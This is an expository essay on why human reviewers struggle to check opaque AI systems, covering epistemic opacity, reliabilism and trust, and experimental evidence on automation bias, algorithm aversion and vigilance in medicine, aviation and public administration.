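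However, the obligation depends on assumptions that won't always hold. Complying is also a moral risk, since unnecessary treatment can do harm, and the doctor can justify it only if she has evidence that the software does better than she does with patients like this one. If the hospital has never tested the software on such patients, complying is no easier to defend than refusing. The obligation also assumes that she has no third option, such as ordering a blood test or waking a colleague. This problem affects screening less than emergency medicine, because a radiologist can usually send a doubtful mammogram to a consensus meeting.

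Even a doctor who has to accept the software's claim may not have to follow its recommendation. Durán and Jongsma argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that justified belief isn't enough to justify a physician's action. A doctor might have good grounds for believing that a patient has cancer and still have to consider whether chemotherapy is right for that patient. This is a real judgement, but it is about treatment, and making it carefully won't reveal a wrong diagnosis.

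Pozzi and colleagues think that better design of the niche can address the problem. They define the harm by what a clinician can assess on the spot, so a design would have to give her a way to assess the output before she must act on it.

### Opacity that training can remove and opacity that it can't

Teaching reviewers how the software works might make them less dependent on it. How far this could succeed depends on why they don't already know. Under Humphreys's standard definition of epistemic opacity, from 2009, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

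San Pedro explains in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that ordinary opacity depends on what a person knows, so learning more can make a process fully transparent to them. Essential opacity depends on the person's capacities, so some of it will remain however much they learn. San Pedro adds that opacity comes in degrees, so the same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and a person can make a process less opaque even if it will never become fully transparent to them.

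A radiologist new to screening software may not know that it analyses only the images, that a score of 10 triggers a second reading, or that it tends to overrate certain calcium deposits. A short course could teach her all of this, but no course could enable her to follow every calculation between the image and the score. Humphreys thought that the computations in most scientific simulations were already so fast and complex that no person or group could reproduce or understand them. Bringing in the software's developers wouldn't remove this limit. According to Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), neither users nor engineers can survey, in real time, the steps that lead to the output of a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots.

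Critics such as Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, have found Humphreys's definition unclear about what the "epistemically relevant elements" of a computation are. If they are large stages, such as working out the state of a simulated climate at a given date, there are few enough that a scientist can know the result of each. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Durán and Nico Formanek proposed repairing the definition in 2018 by calling a process opaque if a person can't survey all the steps of the *justification* for its result. Beisbart reads this as a test of whether people could check the computation's correctness by hand. The idea comes from a debate about the four-colour theorem, whose proof required a computer to examine more than a thousand configurations.

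Beisbart thinks this is still too narrow, and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. His definition is closer to what a reviewer cares about. A radiologist could use the information that a score was high because of a fold of skin, but not a list of the multiplications that produced it.

Under all of these definitions, people may still be able to check an opaque system's outputs. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues designed a small, round, brightly coloured image that people could print and place in any scene to make image-recognition software identify the scene as a toaster. It isn't entirely clear why this works, so the process remains opaque, but anyone who looks at the scene can see that there is no toaster. The doctor given the heart attack prediction, by contrast, has nothing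 to look at that would show whether it is correct. Opacity makes a reviewer dependent on the system when she could check its answer only by examining the process.

The reviewer's existing knowledge therefore matters as much as how the software works, as with Brey's writer and the spelling checker. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, a nine-year-old who uses Grammarly, a program that corrects writing, has very little autonomy, while a professional editor using the same program keeps a high degree of it. The chapter also warns of "autonomy self-deception", in which people become dependent but still believe they are competent. A reviewer deceived in this way would sincerely report that she was checking the output.

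Software that explains other software may not overcome essential opacity. One common method is to build a simpler model meant to reproduce the opaque system's results after the fact. Koskinen points out that nobody can guarantee that such an explanation represents how the original system reached its conclusion. A reviewer who relies on it has a second output to assess, and may be no better placed to assess it than the first.

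### Justified belief without transparency

Perhaps people can be justified in believing a system's outputs without knowing how it works. Most of us trust our eyesight without knowing how the retina works. According to *process reliabilism*, a theory developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process.

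Durán and Formanek's *computational reliabilism* applies the theory to computers. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) contrasts it with approaches that demand transparency. Those approaches justify an output from inside, by revealing the functions and values that produced it, while reliabilism justifies it from outside, with evidence that the system tends to be right. Koskinen reports that Durán and Formanek name four sources of such evidence. Developers can verify and validate the software by checking that it computes correctly and that its results fit the world. They can test its robustness, for instance by checking whether small changes to the inputs or assumptions overturn the results. The software also has a record of successes and failures in use, and experts in the field can apply their own knowledge. People can examine all of this evidence even when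 they can't follow the computation.

The theory explains well why a hospital may be justified in using opaque software, but it is less helpful to a reviewer. Suppose that software classifies 10,000 mammograms as normal or suspicious and gets 99% of them right. The reviewer can expect about 100 mistakes, but knowing the software's accuracy doesn't help her find them. She has an excellent reason to accept each classification, but if she accepts them all, she approves every mistake. If she instead overrides some at random, about 99 of every 100 overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

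More detailed figures would help the reviewer somewhat. Durán quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who co-wrote the paper on harmful dependence and argues that a judgement of reliability requires a way to determine which cases it covers. If the reviewer knows that the software is right only 90% of the time for women with very dense breasts, she can give their mammograms more attention, but she still doesn't know which tenth the software got wrong. To find out, she needs evidence about the individual case, including what philosophers call defeaters.

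Reliabilists could fairly answer that their theory is about when people may believe an output, not how to find errors. But that concedes that the theory is not enough for human review, because under it, a reviewer who has only the software's reliability to go on is justified in approving everything.

Humphreys, who himself favoured a form of reliabilism, raised the related difficulty that the seriousness of errors matters as well as their frequency. In Durán's example, forensic experts use a face-recognition program that nearly always identifies the right suspect, but one day it places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. The program's success rate has hardly changed, but Humphreys thought that a mistake this bad, which he called a statistically insignificant but serious error, was reason enough to stop judging the program reliable. Few human experts would count as reliable if they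 were held to the same standard.

Durán replies that these errors occur when one of the indicators of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. He discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. A number describing the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the format its navigation software used to store it. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. Formal verification, a mathematical method of checking programs, would have detected the fault.

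If Durán is right, people can prevent many serious errors by gathering better evidence of a system's reliability before using it. But no reviewer could have done much in those 37 seconds.

Durán's forensic example also shows that a check requires evidence independent of the system. In ordinary cases, he says, forensic experts have a safety net because a court can draw on other sources, above all DNA. DNA evidence doesn't depend on the face-recognition program, so it can contradict a wrong match. The difficulty arises when there is no DNA evidence and the program becomes a source of knowledge in its own right. The expert can then testify that the program is usually correct, but that would be equally true if the suspect were innocent.

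A system's history of success, one of Durán's four sources, is good evidence only if somebody notices its failures. A missed cancer is usually discovered eventually, but a wrongly refused benefit claim may never be discovered unless a reviewer or the claimant challenges it. If benefits reviewers defer to the system because it has a good record, the mistakes they pass will be counted as successes, and the record will look even better to the next reviewer.

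### Whether anyone can trust an opaque system

Koskinen objects to computational reliabilism on different grounds. She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque software, but she argues that they explain only why scientists may *rely* on it, whereas collaborative science also requires *trust*.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who observed that we can be betrayed by those we trust but only disappointed by what we merely rely on. A scientist who can't check a colleague's measurements relies on the colleague's skill, but also trusts her not to invent the data. Only someone who can take responsibility for her actions can be trusted in this sense. Koskinen asks what justifies a responsible scientist in depending on something, and a feeling of trust, such as a climber might have in a rope, doesn't settle that.

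Relying on instruments used to cause no special difficulty, because it meant trusting people. When people cross a bridge, they trust its engineers and builders rather than the bridge. Likewise, a scientist who doesn't understand a microscope trusts its designers, who do. The designers can vouch that it works and answer for the value judgements built into it, such as how to balance the risk of one kind of mistake against another.

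Koskinen argues that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the workings of an essentially opaque system, because its developers can't fully grasp how it reaches its results any more than its users can. The chain of trust that should lead from the user to a responsible person is therefore broken, and in this sense the user relies on the system blindly.

Koskinen also asks whether treating a scientist and her software as a single extended agent could repair the chain. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require that the scientist be able to monitor the software, which is impossible if the software is essentially opaque. Andy Clark doesn't require this, but then the scientist is supposed to answer for a process she can't monitor, which is hard to reconcile with trust in responsible people. Koskinen claims that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how the use of AI fits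 with the trust on which science depends, but she doesn't conclude that scientists should stop using it.

Koskinen's standard may be too demanding. A hospital that buys screening software could trust the developers to have tested it honestly and to report its failures, even though they can't explain every score. They could betray that trust by hiding bad results, for example, so it is trust in her sense. But it covers only what the developers can know. They can answer for the threshold they chose and how often the software was wrong in their tests, but not for why it gave this particular woman a low score. Trust in honest developers therefore supports the same belief in average reliability that computational reliabilism does, and it doesn't help the reviewer tell which output is wrong.

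A radiologist is the kind of person a patient can trust, but whether her review justifies trust in an automated result depends on what she can honestly vouch for. The patient can trust her to have searched the mammogram carefully if she searched it herself. But if she approved a score she had no means of assessing, she can vouch only for the software's record, and a patient who thinks she is trusting a doctor's judgement is relying on a program.

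## Automation bias

People often follow a computer's output even when they have the means to discover that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A pilot may believe a false report of an engine fire even though he can look at the engine's instruments, and a radiologist may accept a wrongly reassuring score even though she has the mammogram in front of her. This is a serious problem for human checks because even reviewers with the knowledge and evidence to catch a mistake can approve it.

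### When an error counts as bias

The usual definition of automation bias comes from a 1998 study of pilots by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. They described it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking", which means relying on the computer's signal instead of checking the evidence. Acting on a wrong cue is a commission error, and failing to act because the computer raised no alarm is an omission error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who doesn't correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading doesn't match the flight plan.

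The disagreement between the altimeter and the flight plan is essential to the example. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if his instruments contradict it, but not if nothing in the cockpit does, because then he has no reason to doubt it. Researchers can also use this requirement to identify the bias, by checking whether people looked at the contrary evidence. By this definition, the doctor who approves a heart attack prediction that she has no means of checking isn't biased, however often the software is wrong.

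Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the expertise the job requires could, with effort, recognise that it contradicts the output. They exclude evidence that would take an unreasonable amount of time or work to obtain. Some writers have cited the Israeli army's use of Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets during the war in Gaza, as a case of automation bias, because analysts reportedly approved some targets after a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues disagree, arguing that if the analysts had no reasonable time to verify a target, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not to its operators' bias.

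Some people defer to a computer because disagreeing with it is professionally risky, whatever they think of it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment software could predict behaviour, but preferred to use it because it lowered the professional risk of their decisions. American doctors who want to prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that monitors prescriptions, may fear that it will flag them as overprescribers. These people may already recognise that an output is doubtful, so training them to be more vigilant would do little good while their employers or regulators make disagreement risky.

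### The aviation experiments

Research on automation bias began with pilots. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied how pilots used computerised checklists, which designers hoped would stop crews from skipping items. In a simulated engine fire, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots shut it down, even though cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

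The second figure shows that some pilots shut down the wrong engine in a confusing emergency even without a computer's advice. The automated checklist can therefore account only for the difference between the two groups, which is still 50 percentage points.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it did worse at monitoring than those who didn't, missing events that it failed to announce. Some also followed its wrong recommendations, even though these contradicted their training and instruments that were always right.

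An experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000 makes it difficult to argue that these participants reasonably trusted the computer over the instruments. The researchers told participants that the automated system was highly but not perfectly reliable and that the other indicators were fully reliable, so anyone who checked an indicator and found a conflict knew which source to believe.

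In the 1998 simulator study, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make omission errors. Automation bias can have severe consequences outside the simulator. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had complied with the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect.

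### Saving effort or trusting too much

Skitka and colleagues explained automation bias as a way of saving effort. Psychologists describe people as "cognitive misers", who avoid mental work when they can, and following an automated cue saves them the work of finding an answer. In the 2000 experiment, the belief that computers make better decisions was only weakly related to commission errors. Participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they knew in advance that they would be held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Holding them accountable for tracking, another part of the task, did not help. These results fit the effort explanation, under which people with a reason to check should check more, whatever they think of computers.

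A 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. In it, 120 final-year medical students used a simulated electronic prescribing system. In simple cases, wrong advice from the system increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice. The commission errors occurred partly because students who had the advice looked at less of the information that could have shown it was wrong.

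A review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing only one task, such as reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) or looking for cancer on images. Researchers had originally thought that the bias arose mainly when people divided their attention between several tasks, as pilots do. Letting people focus on a single task is therefore not enough to prevent it.

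The other explanation is that people trust a system more than its performance warrants, as Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2002, most participants expected an automated assistant to do much better than a human one before they had seen either at work. Explaining why the automated assistant might make mistakes increased their trust in it, even though the researchers had told participants that it had made twice as many errors as they had. Dijkstra and colleagues found in 1998 that 84 students rated advice as more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert computer system rather than a person, although the reasoning was identical.

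These results show that people can think too highly of computers, but not that this causes them to follow wrong advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If this result is typical, much of what researchers call automation bias may be a general weakness in how people take advice, and physicians who learned to distrust computers might still make the same mistakes when a confident colleague advises them.

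The two explanations are compatible, and Skitka and colleagues suggested when each applies. In their earlier work, participants could easily see all the relevant data, and belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether they followed recommendations that the data contradicted. When the information was harder to get, attention and effort mattered far more than belief. Ignoring contrary evidence that is in plain view saves almost no effort, so trust is the more likely explanation in that case. If finding the evidence means opening three more screens, people may skip the check to avoid the work.

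How a hospital should respond to automation bias depends on the cause. If its radiologists are saving effort, the hospital can make the evidence easier to reach and hold them responsible for accuracy. If they trust the software too much, easier access will help less, because they will see the contrary evidence and discount it.

### Professionals given wrong advice

Sánchez considers a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of the bias in medicine. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The researchers made the first ten correct to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

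| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists then got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

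Sánchez warns against applying these figures to ordinary screening. Software in clinical use is wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and the radiologists knew that no patient would suffer from their answers. The study also compares wrong advice only with right advice, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. Some of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped radiologists with images they would have misjudged alone.

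Another study in Sánchez's review avoids this problem. Ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. These misses were omission errors, since the AI had given the readers nothing to follow. The study was small, and its examinations included far more AI errors than readers would normally see.

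Similar errors occur in ordinary care. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

Advice can also influence people who don't simply adopt it. In *anchoring*, an initial figure pulls a person's own estimate towards it. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and the person's first estimate:

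weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells, the software estimates 60%, and she settles on 40%, she has given the software's estimate a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the software, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its figure.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied automation bias in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with help from a working AI system. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The system was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

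On average, the system made the experts' estimates more accurate. Without a countdown, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 when they used the system. But their estimates also moved towards the system's figures. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the system's figure had a weight of 0.44. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

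These weights probably overstate the anchoring. An expert who estimated the same image twice without any software would give two slightly different answers, both scattered around the truth. A fairly accurate system also gives a figure near the truth, so its figure would help to predict her second answer even if she never saw it. The cases where the system's figures were poor are better evidence, and in those cases experts were still pulled towards the figures, though less strongly.

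Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that moving halfway towards good independent advice can be rational. But if a hospital wants an expert to check the software's figure, her agreement with it is no longer good evidence that the figure is right once she has moved towards it. She may not notice the change, because the experts were more confident on average when they used the system, and those who felt more confident while using it tended to rely on it more.

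Rosbach and colleagues also counted cases in which an expert had been right alone and then made a mistake by following the system. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of genetic test. Experts made such mistakes in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, but the mistaken estimates averaged 27.8 points from the truth under time pressure and 19.4 without it. With only 19 such cases in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

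The 7% is also hard to interpret. The 560 estimates include those where the system was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk when it was wrong must have been higher. But some experts would have crossed the 25% line on a second look without any software, so the system may not have caused all 38 errors.

A language model can give physicians a diagnosis together with fluent reasons for it. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out a randomised trial of what happens when that advice is wrong. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from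 ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received faulty ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Participants could ignore the recommendations, but about 70% used them, according to NEJM Clinician. Both groups received sound advice in three of the six cases, so the faulty advice in the other three probably did more harm than the averages show.

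As with the mammograms, the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done without any. Sánchez adds that the trial had no group of untrained physicians. So it shows that wrong advice could still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course, but it doesn't show that the course was useless.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with similar training diagnosed six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models rated it. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations. However, because the warnings also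 came from software, a physician who avoided an error by heeding a red light did not necessarily find the error herself.

### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish *weak* from *strong* automation bias. A physician shows the weak kind by accepting a wrong automated diagnosis without reading the case notes, and the strong kind by reading them, suspecting a mistake and accepting the diagnosis anyway. Their example of the weak kind is the medical students who looked at less information before prescribing.

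Jovchevski and colleagues judge weak and strong automation bias differently. In high-stakes work, they consider weak bias negligent because the reviewer should have looked, and by not looking she exposed someone else to a risk she could have avoided. A reviewer with strong bias has looked, so they don't charge her with carelessness. They object that she treats the system's judgement as more authoritative than her own when she has evidence that the system is wrong.

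In one of their examples, software classifies a nodule in a patient's lung as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and knows the patient has a significant smoking history, both well-established warning signs. She judges that it probably isn't benign, but sends the patient home because she thinks the software knows better.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this compromises her autonomy. If she is confident in her own judgement, deferring means acting against it. If she is unsure, following the software may be consistent with everything she believes, and they concede that a single case of deference then shows little. They worry about someone who keeps deferring after repeated errors without lowering her trust, since she may no longer be able to revise her beliefs in light of evidence. They also think institutions can cause the problem. A hospital that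 demands a long written justification for every disagreement with the software, but none for agreement, teaches its staff to stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

Their second argument concerns the patient. The hospital keeps a radiologist in the process so that someone will treat the software's answer as open to challenge. If she says afterwards that she saw signs of cancer but trusted the software because it is usually right, she has given a reason to trust it in general, but not a reason to trust it about this patient. Jovchevski and colleagues find this kind of error more troubling than the same error by a system openly allowed to decide alone, because patients can at least know that no one is checking a fully automated system.

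One objection is that strong bias may often be rational. In Rooksby's example, a controller sees a plane on the runway but accepts her system's report that the runway is clear. She fits the definition of strong bias quite well, yet Rooksby thought she acted reasonably. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant is creditworthy but isn't confident. The software rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that its training data contained too few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's, but he defers because the software has served him well in the past. His low confidence doesn't excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the software in this case.

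This reply is convincing about the loan officer, but it depends on his knowing about a particular weakness. A reviewer who merely disagrees with a more accurate system is in a harder position. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system is much better than people at something they can't verify. They also say we can judge whether trust is excessive by whether it led to correct decisions. That works over many decisions, but one bad result doesn't show that a person trusted the system too much.

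Strong bias is also difficult to find in an experiment. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 38 pathology estimates in which experts abandoned a correct answer. But the experts had given those answers at least two weeks earlier, and may well have forgotten them by the time they saw the system's figure. They may have formed only one opinion in the second round, with the figure already in view. In that case, the study shows anchoring rather than experts knowingly overruling themselves. The experts also followed the system from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times, so a rule of never following it would have prevented 38 errors but left 29 others uncorrected.

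Better evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants in a game had to decide whether to cooperate with a stranger. They saw the stranger's record and formed their own view before receiving any advice. Among those who thought the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did when given encouraging advice labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. These people had understood the contrary evidence moments before they set it aside. However, they were only playing a game, and a radiologist who believes she has seen a tumour has much more reason to stick to her own judgment.

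### When people resist the advice

People also reject good advice from computers, a tendency psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes tend to avoid it, even when it plainly does better than they do.

A similar loss may have occurred in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty American physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with the language model GPT-4 and half with conventional resources only. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better if they had followed it uncritically. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions that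 contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but they didn't test either explanation.

Rosbach and colleagues concluded that automation bias was not the main bias in their study of pathologists, whose answers moved to the system's side of the 25% line in only 67 of 560 estimates. In the German screening programme PRAIM, radiologists rejected more than half of the software's safety-net warnings, though nobody yet knows how often they were right to do so.

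A reviewer who distrusts everything the software produces is not a good checker, because she will reject its correct outputs along with its mistakes. A reviewer may also trust the software too little in some cases and too much in others, for instance by resisting it when it contradicts her first impression and accepting its output without checking when it agrees.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. When other information gave participants reason to doubt a prediction, they were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants also showed *selective adherence*, which means they followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype about a social group. They did so whether the advice came from an algorithm or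 a person.

The third experiment, with civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate families who claimed childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If selective adherence returns as memory of a scandal fades, it would be especially harmful in a human check, because reviewers would catch the algorithm's errors about some groups and approve its errors about others.

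Their finding means only that people follow wrong algorithmic advice no more than wrong human advice, which the experiment with relabelled medical advice also found. People may still follow both often. A reviewer who trusts computers and colleagues equally, but too readily, would show no automation bias on this measure and still be a poor check on a computer.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a randomised trial of real consultations with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first described their symptoms to a chatbot, which wrote a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. When patients had used the chatbot on their own, consultations were 28.7% shorter than those without it.

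If the specialists had been copying the chatbot's conclusions, their notes on these patients should have differed from their notes on the others. Tao and colleagues tried to tell the two sets apart with a statistical classifier, which did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences in the recorded diagnoses, tests or treatments. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists didn't adopt the chatbot's content directly.

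The trial by Tao and colleagues is weaker evidence about automation bias. Specialists read each report on the patient's phone, a setup chosen to prevent copying, and spent about 15 seconds on it. Many of the specialists' notes were missing. Where notes existed, they conflicted with the report in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the part of the consultation. If a chatbot suggests what a specialist would have written anyway, her notes will look the same whether she reached her own conclusion or accepted the chatbot's. Automation bias appears only when an output is wrong, and the trial didn't test specialists with reports known to contain errors.

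This helps to explain why experiments with planted errors find so much more bias than studies of ordinary work. Planted errors give every participant several chances to go wrong, while a specialist with a good chatbot may have few. Researchers also calculated the experiments' figures differently. The radiologists' low scores come only from mammograms with wrong suggestions, whereas Rosbach and colleagues divided the pathologists' errors by all estimates, including those where the system was right. So the large gap between these figures is weak evidence that radiologists are more easily misled than pathologists.

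Some of the difference is probably real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, but to check a suggested BI-RADS category she has to rate the whole mammogram herself. Sánchez thinks diagnoses from language models raise the same difficulty, because checking one requires much the same reasoning as reaching it.

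Automation bias probably also depends on what mistakes people have seen the system make. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions in a row. The pathologists' system did badly on about half of the images, and they could see which cells it had identified, so they had reason to doubt it and a way to check it. Users of a good screening program see mostly correct suggestions, as the radiologists did at the start, but for far longer.

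## Rare errors, review volume and loss of skill

A good system seldom makes mistakes, which makes its reviewer's job harder. The reviewer has to stay alert for errors that rarely occur, and gets little practice at handling them. Psychologists described this problem in factories and cockpits decades before hospitals had software that could read a mammogram.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants where automatic controllers had taken over most of the operators' work. Designers who think people are unreliable try to remove them from the system, but still leave operators the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring, and that automation takes away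 the practice they need to take over.

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again. He will also have to take over when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, without a clear picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must act at once has no time for this.

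Bainbridge's argument that monitoring is "an impossible task" is more troubling for human review. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If the company can fully specify the rules for a decision, the computer will apply them faster and more accurately than any person, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following them. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to say why the operator's judgement should override the computer's when they disagree.

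Bainbridge's description is too strong for some kinds of review. A radiologist may be less accurate than the software overall but still be better at finding certain cancers, or may know about a lump that isn't in the software's input. The description fits best when the person and the computer work on the same question from the same information, and the computer is better on every kind of case.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

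Bainbridge's claim that people monitor badly came from research that began in the Second World War. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, recount how Norman Mackworth was asked in 1943 to find out why British airmen watching radar screens missed German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

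Bainbridge concluded that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's figures show only a partial decline, but even a modest decline matters if the operator misses a serious fault. Bainbridge thought an alarm would have to replace the operator's monitoring, which leaves open who would notice if the alarm failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

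In *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Klein and Feltmate report that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be more attentive had no effect, so a hospital probably can't fix the problem by reminding its reviewers to concentrate. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one when unsure, or stop looking.

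As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, unlike the signals in Mackworth's task, which vanished after a moment. People still miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested for this effect in a hospital. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 breast radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

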